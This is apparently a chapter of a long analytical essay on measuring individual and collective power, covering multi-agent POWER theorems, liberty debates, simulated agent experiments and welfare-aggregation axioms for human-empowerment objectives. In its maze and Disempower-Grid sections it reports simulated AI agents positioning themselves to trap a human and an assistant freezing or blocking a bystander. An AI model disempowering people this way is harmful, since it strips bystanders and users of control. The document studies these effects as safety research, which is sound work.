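Assuming no coordination understates the power of almost any real society, because people already share languages, prices, calendars and laws. It can also overstate that power, because total capacity assumes well-chosen habits that someone would have to arrange, and because a crowd tossing coins scores a full bit under majority rule without controlling anything. The assumption is more useful for comparison than for description. The difference between a society's power under its present institutions and under full coordination estimates how much it could gain by organising itself better, with no new technology or resources.

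## How one member's power depends on what others do

We can measure each member's power separately and add up the results, instead of treating a civilization as one agent. This avoids the question of who selects the joint action. But what one person can bring about depends on what everyone else does, so measuring anyone's power still requires an assumption about how other people behave.

Suppose Ana and two others choose between two options by majority vote, and Ana's reward for each option is uniform between 0 and 1, as in the earlier examples. If the other two vote whichever way she wants, she always gets the option she prefers, and her POWER is 0.67. If they each vote by coin toss, she gets it three-quarters of the time, and her POWER is 0.58. If they always vote for the same fixed option, her vote never matters, and her POWER is 0.5. If they always vote against her, her POWER is 0.33.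 Ana has the same single vote and the same range of goals in each case. All four figures are new calculations from the formula.

Adding up individual voters' power is even less reliable, because the total can be higher or lower than the power they have together. In a majority vote among three people, a voter has 1 bit of empowerment when the other two disagree with each other and 0 bits when they agree. If the result is 2 to 1, either voter on the winning side could have reversed it, so the individual figures are 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2 bits. If the result is 3 to 0, nobody could have changed it alone, so the sum is 0. The three voters together control exactly 1 bit in both cases. Measuring each voter under the most favourable assumption gives a total of 3 bits, but the three assumptions cannot all be true, because at least two of three people choosing between two options must agree.

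### POWER with several players

Stavrianos, in a research project that Turner supervised, wrote the assumption about other people into the definition of POWER. The setting is a Bayesian game, in which each player starts with a private goal, called a type. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is, but players see only their own. All players then act once, at the same time. A strategy states what a player does for each type, possibly with some randomness, and a strategy profile σ lists everyone's strategies. The definition is

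POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)], with the maximum over player i's actions aᵢ and the average over player i's types tᵢ

Here σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i, and fᵢ is player i's expected reward from an action when the others follow those strategies. Player i's own strategy does not appear in the formula, so a player's POWER depends on how everyone else behaves, not on how well the player is currently doing.

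Turner first considered a worst-case definition, in which power is the ability to get one's way against everyone's best efforts, but decided that it was not quite right. Under this definition, almost everyone has almost no power. For example, nobody in a city can guarantee themselves a loaf of bread if every baker, shopkeeper and passer-by is determined to prevent it. The definition's advantage is that, like the coalition guarantees of game theory, it requires no forecast of what others will do.

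The main theorem concerns constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total c, so that one player's gain is always someone else's loss. In such a game the players' POWERs add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c if and only if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The proof is one line:

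Σ POWER(i, σ) ≥ Σ E[reward of player i under σ] = E[Σ rewards] = c

The inequality holds because the best available action is at least as good as whatever the player actually does. The next step swaps the order of the sum and the average, and the last holds because the rewards always total c. Equality holds only if every player is already doing as well as possible against the others, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

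A coin game shows how far the total can rise above c. Two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins 1 point if the coins match, and the other wins 1 point if they differ, so c is 1. If both toss fair coins, neither can expect more than 0.5 points whatever they do, and the POWERs add up to 1. If both show heads three-quarters of the time, each could win with probability 0.75 by exploiting the other's habit, and the total is 1.5. If both always show heads, either could win every time, and the total is 2. Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners playing chess, either of whom could easily win with perfect play.

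Total POWER in a constant-sum game therefore tends to fall as everyone plays better. The theorem establishes only where the minimum lies, however, so the total need not fall with every improvement. For example, if both players always show heads, the loser's best possible reply is to switch to tails. But the former winner could then win by switching too, so the total stays at 2.

The sum of members' POWER would be a strange figure to report for a civilization, because two careless generals would have a higher total than two competent ones. The sum is correct, but it combines outcomes that cannot happen together. Each general's POWER is what he could achieve if he alone improved, and if both improve, neither achieves it.

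When the theorem appeared, the commenter adamShimi objected that it was obvious, since playing better in such a game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that it had surprised him, because he had expected the POWERs to add up to the constant under any strategies. At first he had not believed the theorem. He also thought it worthwhile to have a proof that uses the same notion of power as the single-agent results. adamShimi was partly persuaded, but he had also made a more serious complaint, that the definition hides much of the difficulty inside σ, because somebody has to find out what the other players will actually do. Another reader suggested measuring each player's share of the total, so that general incompetence would not count as an increase in power. Turner thought this would conceal a real phenomenon.

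The complaint about σ seems to me the most important one for a civilization. Assuming that everyone plays well does not resolve it, because many games have several equilibria. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 2, and if they crash, each gets 0. When both expect the first driver to go straight, the first has a POWER of 3 and the second has 1. When they expect the reverse, these values are reversed. If each goes straight half the time, both have 1.5. All three outcomes are equilibria with the same cars, options and goals, so the differences in power come entirely from what the drivers expect of each other. Turner pointed out that the definition also leaves out commitment. This is a kind of power too, because a driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel can force the other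 to swerve.

### Whether one person's gain is another's loss

The constant-sum theorem would matter a great deal if societies were constant-sum games. The philosopher Hillel Steiner has argued that something close to this is true of liberty. A critical essay in *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* quotes one of his premises, that "We unavoidably restrict one another's freedom." On his account, a person is free to do something only if they control the physical space and objects involved. If I control a field at noon, you do not, so others lose whatever liberty one person gains, and the total in a society stays constant.

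Ian Carter rejected this conservation claim in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He measures a person's freedom by the combinations of actions they could perform, and the number of combinations behaves differently from the number of things they control. To see how much the choice of unit matters, suppose two people divide four tools between them, and each tool can be in use or idle. The last column assumes that each combination of uses has its own reward, drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

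| Division of the tools | Tools controlled, total | Combinations, total | Bits, total | POWER, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 17 | 4 | 1.44 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1.56 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1.60 |

The total is constant when counted in tools or in bits, as Steiner claims. It is largest when one person has everything if we count combinations, and when the tools are evenly divided if we measure POWER. So whether the total is conserved depends partly on the unit. Conservation also requires a fixed stock of things to control. The total falls by every measure if a tool breaks, and rises if the two people build a bridge that both can cross.

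The abolition of slavery in the United States is a good test of any such total. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* notes that abolition freed about 12% of the population, and that we could confidently call the society freer if it had only added freedoms. But it also took away the slaveholders' control over other people's labour. If we counted only who controls each hour of labour, we would find a transfer and no gain, and most people would take that as a reason to distrust the count. No measure of individual power can settle whether the slaveholder's loss should have the same weight as the slave's gain, because that is a question about how to combine people's powers.

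Political scientists have had a similar dispute about power. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011) traces the zero-sum view from Thucydides, Machiavelli and the mercantilists to present-day scholars of international relations. Robert Gilpin wrote that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss, even when both grow richer. William Riker treated democratic politics as purely zero-sum for the sake of precision, though he admitted that common advantages exist.

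In *Elements of Law*, Thomas Hobbes describes power as the excess of one man's power over another's, since equal powers in conflict cancel out. In *Leviathan*, however, he defines it as a man's "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", which doesn't require anyone else to lose. Read argues that people can gain or lose power together, although he finds the two most developed theories that allow this, by Talcott Parsons and Hannah Arendt, insightful but flawed.

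Empowerment and POWER follow the definition in *Leviathan* by measuring the ability to bring things about. Neither formula requires one agent to lose when another gains, so any conflict between members has to come from the world model and the assumed goals. The calculation will show mostly rivalry if people mostly compete over fixed stocks, and mutual gains if they can build bridges. The measures can therefore show what a given model implies, but they cannot settle the political scientists' dispute.

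The opposite extreme from a constant-sum game is one where all players have identical rewards. Stavrianos suspects that each player then has as much POWER as if everyone else did exactly what that player wanted. This fails for some strategy profiles, including some equilibria. Suppose two drivers both get 1 for choosing the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. If each tosses a coin, they are in equilibrium, but each has a POWER of 0.5, while the best case is 1. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, also warn that when cooperating agents learn only to maximise a common reward, power can become so concentrated that a single agent's failure ruins the outcome for all of them.

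### A human and an AI in a maze

Most situations lie between those extremes, and Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated one of them. Two agents, H for a human and A for a powerful AI, move around a small grid. The researchers draw a pair of reward functions at random and train H first, while A moves randomly, as if no AI existed yet. They then freeze H's policy and train A against it. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem to stand still. The researchers repeat the training for many pairs of reward functions and, for each combination of positions, average how well each agent does from there.

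This procedure replaces the missing forecast of others' behaviour with a rule about who adapts to whom. This avoids the problem of multiple equilibria but changes what POWER means for H. A's figure still measures the best A could do, while H's measures how well its old behaviour works in a world that A now dominates, leaving out anything H might gain by learning.

On a 3×3 grid, agents with identical goals had identical POWER everywhere. H even had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because A made better use of a good position on H's behalf. When the two agents' goals were independent, H's POWER was lowest where A had the most options. Across all 81 combinations of positions, the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5. The researchers then made the goals gradually more similar, and the POWER correlation reached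 zero only when the goals had a correlation of about 0.2. Harris uses the term "instrumental misalignment by default" for this pattern, in which agents with unrelated final goals disagree about which situations are useful.

The researchers repeated the experiment with independent goals in a maze of 31 cells. When the agents were short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.1, H had the most POWER when it was at a junction and A was at a dead end. In one comparison with H in the same cell, H's POWER was 0.680 when A was in a corridor and 0.653 when A was at a junction.

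In these first runs the agents could pass through each other. A further rule then stopped them from occupying the same cell.

| Correlation between the two agents' POWERs | Discount factor 0.1 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The rule made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both lost POWER when they were next to each other and so both favoured staying apart. It made far-sighted agents more opposed. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and the heat maps show that A's POWER peaked exactly where A could trap H inside.

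The agents conflicted even when they could walk through each other because the researchers gave each combination of the two positions its own random reward. Whenever A moves, the rewards of all the cells around H change. If H's goals had concerned only its own position, A could not have affected H's POWER in the runs without blocking. The result therefore depends on agents caring where others are, which may be a fair assumption about politics but is much less fair for personal choices such as what to eat for breakfast. Harris describes the findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and notes that the policy A follows while H is learning affected the results fairly strongly.

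### Other people's actions as noise

Empowerment needs an assumption about other agents just as POWER does. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the other agents' actions as noise. Capdepuy and colleagues modelled two senders with one shared receiver, whereas here each agent has a receiver of its own, namely its own future state, and everyone else's actions interfere with the signal. Engineers call this an interference channel. For an agent with one kind of action and one quantity to control, the formula reduces to

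Empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + S/(N + I))

where S is the strength of the agent's own effect on that quantity, N is the noise in its sensor, and I is the strength of everyone else's effects on it. An agent with S = 3 and N = 1 has 1 bit when it is alone. If an equally strong neighbour disturbs it as much as it affects itself, I is also 3 and empowerment falls to 0.40 bits. The neighbour is in the same position, so the two have 0.81 bits between them, less than either would have alone. If they took turns, each would average 0.5 bits, but neither has a reason to hold back on its own. The numbers are again new, and they show that an equilibrium can leave everyone with less power than a simple agreement would.

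When there are many kinds of action, each agent must also divide a limited budget of effort among them. The best division puts most effort where there is least noise, but each agent's effort is noise for the others, so its best division depends on theirs. Shah and colleagues solve this by iterative water-filling, named for the way water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor is deepest where the floor is lowest. One agent finds its best division while the others' stay fixed, then the next agent does the same, and the rounds continue until no agent changes its division. The result is a Nash equilibrium, and under certain conditions it is the only one. The method relies on a simplified model in which actions are small and have proportional effects.

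The researchers first applied this to two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent turns only its own hinge and observes only its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it swung upright and held the weaker one down through the tendon. When the two were about equally strong, both could stand upright, though each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. In another version, the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, and the left-hand pendulum could then stand up at strengths that would otherwise have been too low. How much a weak member can do therefore depends on both the strong member's goal and its strength.

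The second experiment used a flock of 125 simulated agents moving at constant speed. Each was pulled towards the average direction of its neighbours but could also steer. Without steering, the whole flock soon moved in one direction, and average empowerment fell steadily as individuals lost control of their headings. When every agent steered to increase its own empowerment, the flock split into two bands moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In a related run with 100 agents, 99 acted to empower a single leader. They lined up with each other, and the leader moved against them.

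An earlier model, whose agents had a very similar motive, produced the opposite pattern. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (Charlesworth and Turner, 2019; this is Matthew Turner, not the Turner who defined POWER), each agent sees its neighbours as dark patches on a ring of 40 sensors. At every step it can go straight on at one of three speeds or turn slightly left or right. It looks four steps ahead, counts the different views it could reach after each of these five moves, and picks the move with the highest count. Groups of 50 agents stayed together and moved almost in parallel, with an alignment score of about 0.98, where 1 means perfectly parallel, even though alignment is not part of the rule. Small changes in position alter an agent's view most when it is surrounded by companions moving the same way, so a very orderly flock gives its members the most varied futures.

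To count future views, an agent has to predict where the others will be. In their main runs, Charlesworth and Turner assumed that every other agent would keep flying straight. All the agents actually steer, but the assumption becomes nearly true once the flock has aligned. They also tried forecasts based on a particular degree of alignment. They ran the model, used the resulting alignment for the next forecast, and repeated this until forecast and behaviour agreed. One of these forecasts failed when it was based on alignment below about 0.9, because the flock then broke up. A forecast about other members can help to create the behaviour it describes, and this seems at least as likely among people, who read forecasts about themselves.

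The two flocks differ in more than their measure of power, so comparing them doesn't show that counting futures leads to unity and channel capacity leads to division. The agents in one flock observe their neighbours, while those in the other observe only their own heading. Only one flock has a built-in pull towards alignment. Shah and colleagues themselves emphasise the choice of sensors. Still, "everyone tries to keep their options open" is clearly too vague to predict whether a group will agree or split. A prediction must specify which options the members try to keep open and what each member expects the others to do.

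### An assistant and a bystander

In the flocks, everyone pursues the same kind of aim. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies a less symmetrical case, in which an AI assistant tries to help one person while another is present. Its test suite, Disempower-Grid, places a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each move towards their own goals. The assistant does not know these goals, and it learns to increase the user's empowerment without taking the bystander's into account.

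The researchers say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's empowerment, summed over an episode, is lower than it would be with an assistant that moves at random. Their version of empowerment covers the next three steps and omits the maximisation over the agent's choices. They estimate it by having everyone else move randomly during those steps. The estimate therefore accounts for a box that the assistant has already put in the way, but not one that it is about to put there.

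The first version of the paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, compared four training objectives, none of which required the assistant to know what the user wanted. It used 110 layouts that differed in where the goals and their keys were. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of those layouts.

Yang and colleagues then trained the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They report that this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. (The appendix to the paper's first version counts 51 layouts in which it rose and 55 in which it did not, which would reverse the two percentages.) Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it finished only about 2% above its level with a random assistant. Compared with an assistant devoted to the user alone, the new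 assistant gave the bystander some protection and a higher reward, but the user's reward fell significantly. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the researchers say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

The later version of the paper used 400 randomly generated layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. It also added an objective under which the assistant infers the user's goal and helps achieve it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

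| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the paper's definition, any decrease counts, however small. An assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could score close to 50% through random variation alone, so rates near 50% are weak evidence of harm. The bottom row is much stronger evidence, because the layouts and abilities are the same in both columns, yet the bystander almost always loses power under one objective and usually does not under the other.

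The researchers again explain the difference by what the assistant assumes about the bystander. An assistant that calculates the user's empowerment assumes the bystander moves randomly, so it already allows for the disturbance. An assistant that pursues the user's inferred goal seems to treat the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the recorded behaviour, in which the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

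Other layouts produced less direct kinds of harm. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began behind a box in a corner. The assistant could have moved the box but never did, because the user's goal never appeared there. The assistant did not need to be hostile, or to know what the bystander wanted, to cause any of this harm.

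### What small simulated worlds can show about societies

A single experiment of this kind can show that an assistant with a harmless aim can still affect other people's power, or that agents with unrelated goals can have reason to get in each other's way. Researchers can also make comparisons that historians can't, by keeping a layout fixed, changing one objective and running the same world again. Training all three agents in Disempower-Grid took less than a minute per layout. Anyone who proposes a measure of a civilization's power could test it this way first, since there is little reason to trust a measure for eight billion people if it gives absurd results for three agents and some boxes.

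The percentages describe only the layouts that the researchers' programs generate. The program behind the 400 random layouts deliberately starts the user where boxes can restrict their movement, so that the assistant has something to do. Nobody knows how often real situations resemble this, so the rates of 27% and 96% are not estimates of how often real assistants disempower real bystanders.

The simulated people are also unusually passive. In both the maze and Disempower-Grid, they follow fixed policies while the AI learns. A real bystander who found an assistant standing in the doorway every day would complain to the user, use another door, or get a rule passed against it. Such responses could restore much of the lost power, but they could also start a contest that leaves everyone with less power. Yang and colleagues describe adding an adaptive bystander as an important extension of their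 work. With more than a handful of agents, alliances would also form, and forecasts of what others will do would have to cover groups as well as individuals.

Small grids also tend to overstate rivalry. Two agents that cannot share a cell compete for space from the start, and the researchers decide how much space there is. The assistant in Disempower-Grid can sometimes clear a path that helps both people, but nobody in these worlds can build a second floor, invent a tool or teach another agent a new move. People in real societies do these things all the time, so an experiment would have to include them to test whether one person's power mainly limits or mainly supports other people's.

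## Combining individual powers into one number

Once we have a forecast of how other people will behave, we can calculate the power of each member of a civilization in bits. We then need a rule that combines these eight billion figures to determine whether the civilization as a whole gained or lost power. Economists have the same problem with incomes and well-being, and call such a rule a social welfare function. The choice of rule is partly ethical, because it determines how much one person's loss counts against another's gain.

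### What a transfer does under different rules

A person with b bits of power can reliably choose among 2ᵇ outcomes, so 2 bits correspond to 4 options. Suppose two people have 2 bits each, and power then moves from one to the other while the total stays at 4 bits. The table shows four ways of averaging their numbers of options. All figures in this section are new calculations unless the text names a source.

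| Average number of options | 2 and 2 bits | 3 and 1 bits | 4 and 0 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 4 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Geometric mean | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmonic mean | 4 | 3.2 | 1.88 |
| Minimum | 4 | 2 | 1 |

All four belong to a family called the power mean, which *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses to compare the results of elections. With X for the number of options each person has, it is

((1/n) · Σ Xᵖ)^(1/p)

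Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary mean, values near 0 approximate the geometric mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person matters, a rule that economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. As p rises towards infinity, only the best-off person matters, which largely represents unfairness. *Optimal Voting* includes this case mainly because it belongs to the same family.

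The ordinary mean of people's options rises when a bit of power moves from a weaker person to a stronger one, because each bit doubles a person's options and the stronger person has more to double. The geometric mean does not change, because its logarithm is the average number of bits. For the same reason, a sum of bits doesn't depend on who has them, including the summed empowerment that Yang and colleagues used to train an assistant. The harmonic mean and the minimum both fall when power moves from the weak to the strong, but the minimum depends only on the worst-off person. If three people have 0, 5 and 5 bits, the minimum stays the same even if the second and third lose almost everything.

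Under the Pigou–Dalton principle in economics, a transfer from someone better off to someone worse off improves matters, or at least does no harm, as long as it does not reverse their order. Applying the principle to bits rather than options means accepting a much larger loss of options for the sake of equality. For example, moving one bit from a person with 4 bits to a person with none destroys eight options and creates one.

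### From goals to one person's power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive an inequality-averse rule for power from axioms, which are requirements stated in advance. They want an AI system to increase many people's power without having to know what any of them wants. They published an earlier version as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025).

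They start with one person and one possible goal. A goal is a set of states, and the person attains it when the world enters one of them. The person's goal-attainment capability in state s is

C(s) = 1 if s satisfies the goal, and otherwise C(s) = γ · E[C(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor. C is 0 in a final state that does not satisfy the goal. The result is a discounted probability of success. If γ is 0.99 and the person has an 80% chance of reaching the goal in exactly three steps, and otherwise never reaches it, C is 0.99³ × 0.8, or 0.78.

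The average E relies on a model of human behaviour in which the person pursues the goal with ordinary human competence, while everyone else behaves as they would on average across their own possible goals. C therefore allows for mistakes and habits, whereas channel capacity and POWER assume the best possible choices.

The axioms require C to depend only on how likely each course of events is, to equal 0 only for goals that are out of reach, and to equal 1 only for goals already attained. It must also be possible to calculate C from its values one step later. These requirements and two further technical conditions still allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one for practical reasons.

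Individual power combines the capabilities for all of a person's possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of individual power. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so an unreliable goal counts for less than the probability of attaining it. On the noisy right road from the earlier examples, the traveller could choose among three valleys and reached the chosen one 80% of the time. If we count only the valleys as goals, ignore discounting and set ζ to 2, the traveller has log₂(3 × 0.64), or 0.94 bits. That is slightly less than the 1 bit of a traveller who can reliably reach either of two valleys, so the two roads rank in the same order by individual power as by empowerment.

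Each part of the formula comes from particular axioms. The sum follows from requiring that all goals be treated alike, that I increase smoothly with every capability, and that goals with the same capability in two situations never affect how those situations compare. A preference for reliability puts ζ above 1. The power function is needed so that discounting every goal equally never changes which of two situations gives more power. The logarithm makes power add up across independent parts of life.

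Two of these axioms are ethical choices. Treating all goals alike gives the goal of staying alive the same weight as the goal of owning a blue hat. The preference for reliability makes two certain options worth more than four that each succeed half the time, although each set gives two expected successes.

Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2 for symmetry. Someone who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs then has log₂ k bits of power, and someone who faces k equally likely outcomes with no control has −log₂ k. This argument applies when goals concern only final outcomes. The 2026 paper also requires every state, including the present one, to satisfy at least one possible goal. Power then can't fall below zero, so the symmetry disappears.

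### From individuals to a population

Present aggregate power combines the individual figures:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all members

The positive number ξ (xi) sets the strength of inequality aversion. With ξ = 1, each person's term in the sum is 1 divided by their effective number of options. A person with 0 bits of power adds 1, a person with 2 bits adds 1/4, and a very powerful person adds almost nothing. P is higher when the sum is smaller.

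If two people have 2 bits each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 and P is 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, P is 0.68. If one has 4 and the other has 0, the sum is 1/16 + 1 and P is about −0.09, even though the total is still 4 bits. With ξ = 1, P equals the logarithm of the harmonic mean in the earlier table, minus log₂ n, where n is the number of people.

The table lists the axioms and what each one contributes.

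| Axiom | Requirement | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Only individual powers matter | P is a function of the I values |
| Anonymity | It does not matter who has which power | Everyone has the same weighting function |
| Continuity and strict increase | More power for anyone raises P, without jumps | With independence, gives a sum over people |
| Independence | People whose power is the same in both situations do not affect the comparison | With strict increase, gives a sum over people |
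| Disempowerment focus | Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing | Each person's term shrinks to zero as their power grows |
| Delay invariance | Discounting all capabilities equally does not change the ranking | Terms are exponential or linear in bits |
| Pigou–Dalton, or limited trade-off | Transfers to the weaker help, or some losses have no possible compensation | Leaves only the falling exponential |
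| Additivity for one person | A single person's power adds up across independent parts of life | Gives the outer logarithm |

Continuity and additivity for one person are mostly technical. Individualism is an ethical position because it denies that a community's power matters apart from the power of its members. Anonymity rules out giving more weight to citizens, parents or the wise. Strict increase is also an ethical position, because it counts more power for a tyrant as a gain if nobody else loses any. Independence excludes rules that weigh people by their rank in society.

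Heitzig and Potham use either the Pigou–Dalton principle or limited trade-off to rule out the simple sum of bits, but neither is strictly necessary for their proof. Disempowerment focus already requires each person's term to approach zero as their power grows without limit, which excludes both a linear term and a rising exponential. Disempowerment focus and delay invariance, together with the axioms above them in the table, therefore imply inequality aversion.

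Delay invariance determines how the rule treats sacrifices. It requires the ranking to stay the same when every capability is discounted by the same factor, which subtracts the same number of bits from everyone. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2024) studies this type of rule for incomes. It examines how much one person can be asked to give up so that another can gain without limit, when both start with the same income. Under rules of the same form as P, that amount is the same whatever income they start with. In bits, the limit is 1/ξ when one other person gains and log₂(3)/ξ when two others do.

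With ξ = 1, Ana can lose up to 1 bit, which is half her options, for Ben's sake. Measured in options, P corresponds to an income rule with an inequality-aversion coefficient of ξ + 1. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite surveys in which people's answers implied average coefficients of 2.9 and 3.27 for income. If options resembled income, ξ would therefore be about 2. The comparison is loose, however. Heitzig and Potham think money may be roughly proportional to bits instead, because people can pay others to make independent choices for them.

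Small trades are less extreme. Heitzig and Potham calculate that when people have many options and ξ is 1, taking one option from someone requires giving at least two to an equally powerful person, or at least five to a person with twice as many options.

When there is more than one person, P for several areas of life combined is also not the sum of P for each area. Suppose two people each have 1 bit of choice about work and 1 bit about where to live. P is 0 for each area separately but 1 for both together, because the combined calculation subtracts log₂ 2 once instead of twice. So a statistical office could not calculate P for health, work and travel separately and then add the results.

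### Protecting a person's last bit

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to discourage an AI system from taking away a person's last choice between two options. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person adds 1 and the other still adds something, however powerful they become, so the sum rises above 1 and P falls.

A corollary in the 2026 paper extends this to larger groups. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, then no gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 1, the result covers only one other person. To cover 8 billion others, ξ must be at least log₂(8 billion + 1), or about 33.

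With ξ = 1, the protection is weak in a large population. If two other people rise from 1 bit to slightly more than 2 bits each, their gains outweigh one person's loss of their last bit. If 8 billion others start with 1 bit, a gain of less than two ten-billionths of a bit each is enough.

The ξ needed to protect one person's last bit of power against any further gains by others depends on how much power the others already have. If 8 billion others have 10 bits each, a ξ of about 3.3 is enough. If they have 34 bits each, even ξ = 1 is enough. A finer list of goals gives everyone more bits, so the modeller can change the strength of this protection by changing the list, without intending to make an ethical decision.

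The rule can let people with less than 1 bit lose everything. If two people have half a bit each and ξ is 1, one of them can fall to 0 as long as the other rises above 1.27 bits. Someone who is certain to attain one goal and has a 64% chance of attaining another could have half a bit. Fleurbaey and Zambrano make the same complaint about income rules of this type, which never guarantee that a sufficiently poor person keeps anything.

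Heitzig and Potham admit that this level of inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But no choice of ξ will satisfy everyone, because two reasonable demands conflict. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, calls them aggregation and non-aggregation. Aggregation means one person's tiny loss should not outweigh great gains for everyone else. Non-aggregation means a great gain for one badly off person should outweigh tiny losses for many who are well off.

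The philosopher T. M. Scanlon illustrated the second demand with a man named Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him no matter how many people are watching.

Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proved in 2010 that no rule can meet both demands along with three common conditions: the principle that a gain for everyone is an improvement, the Pigou–Dalton principle, and replication invariance (copying the whole population does not change which of two situations is better). Sakamoto shows that a stronger form of aggregation, in which large gains for some fixed number of people always outweigh one person's small loss, conflicts with non-aggregation even without replication invariance or the Pigou–Dalton principle.

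The proof builds a chain of steps, each acceptable under the rule. First, several poor people each receive a large gain, at a tiny loss to many rich people. Each poor person then gives up the gain a little at a time, and each of these small losses brings a large benefit to a different group of rich people. Sakamoto chooses the numbers so that the whole chain leaves everyone worse off than at the start.

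P with a fixed ξ meets the three common conditions, so it must fail one of the two demands. It fails non-aggregation, because enough tiny losses always add up to more than Jones's rescue is worth. Raising ξ to 33 because there are 8 billion people is an attempt to protect him by making the rule depend on population size. Sakamoto's own solution also depends on population size, because it combines average well-being with an extra term for people below a threshold and changes the weights with the number of people. Both therefore violate replication invariance, since the same policy could be right for a town and wrong for a country made up of a thousand identical towns.

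Moving all the way to the minimum creates the opposite problem. Sakamoto proves that a strong version of non-aggregation, combined with anonymity, replication invariance and the condition that any gain without a loss is an improvement, leaves only the leximin rule. This rule compares the worst-off people first, then the next worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. Under leximin, doubling everyone else's power would be a change for the worse if the worst-off person lost a hundredth of a bit.

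Less extreme rules can behave in nearly the same way. Sakamoto considers one that gives each person about 1% less weight than the next worse-off person. In a population of a million, it ranks everyone having a well-being of 100 above one person having 90, 999 having 100 and all the rest having 300.

### When the number of people changes

If n people have I bits each, their terms add up to n · 2^(−ξI), and the formula becomes

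P = ξI − log₂ n

Doubling the population therefore lowers P by one bit, even if every newcomer is as powerful as everyone else. With ξ = 1, 8 billion people with 20 bits each score −12.9, while a single survivor with 20 bits scores 20. In an empty population, the sum is zero and its negative logarithm is infinite, so extinction gets the best possible score. The death of a powerless person also raises P, from −0.09 to 4 in the pair with 4 bits and 0 bits.

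Adding a person with ordinary power always lowers P under any formula that satisfies two of the axioms, not just the exponential one. Disempowerment focus implies that adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged. Strict increase implies that then reducing that person's power to any ordinary level lowers P.

Heitzig and Potham apply P to a fixed set of people, so nobody drops out of the sum by dying. They note that very large settings are likely to raise problems of population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. A measure for a whole civilization can't avoid these problems, because births and deaths replace almost all of its members over a century.

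One repair is to replace the sum with an average:

M = −(1/ξ) · log₂((1/n) · Σ 2^(−ξI))

M is the number of bits that would give the same score if everyone had that many. Fleurbaey and Zambrano use the corresponding figure for incomes, called the equally-distributed equivalent. Economists often use averages. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026), for example, weights social groups by population share and adjusts the weights if the planner dislikes unequal opportunity.

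Two other repairs keep the original P. One uses a fixed roster, so people who die stay in the sum with 0 bits. The other treats any population below a minimum size as a failure. The table compares them for ξ = 1, with a roster of 8 billion and a minimum of 1 billion, assuming everyone alive has 20 bits.

| People alive | Original P | Average M | P with fixed roster | P with minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
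| 8 billion | −12.9 | 20 | −12.9 | −12.9 |
| 1 billion | −9.9 | 20 | −32.7 | −9.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | −32.9 | failure |
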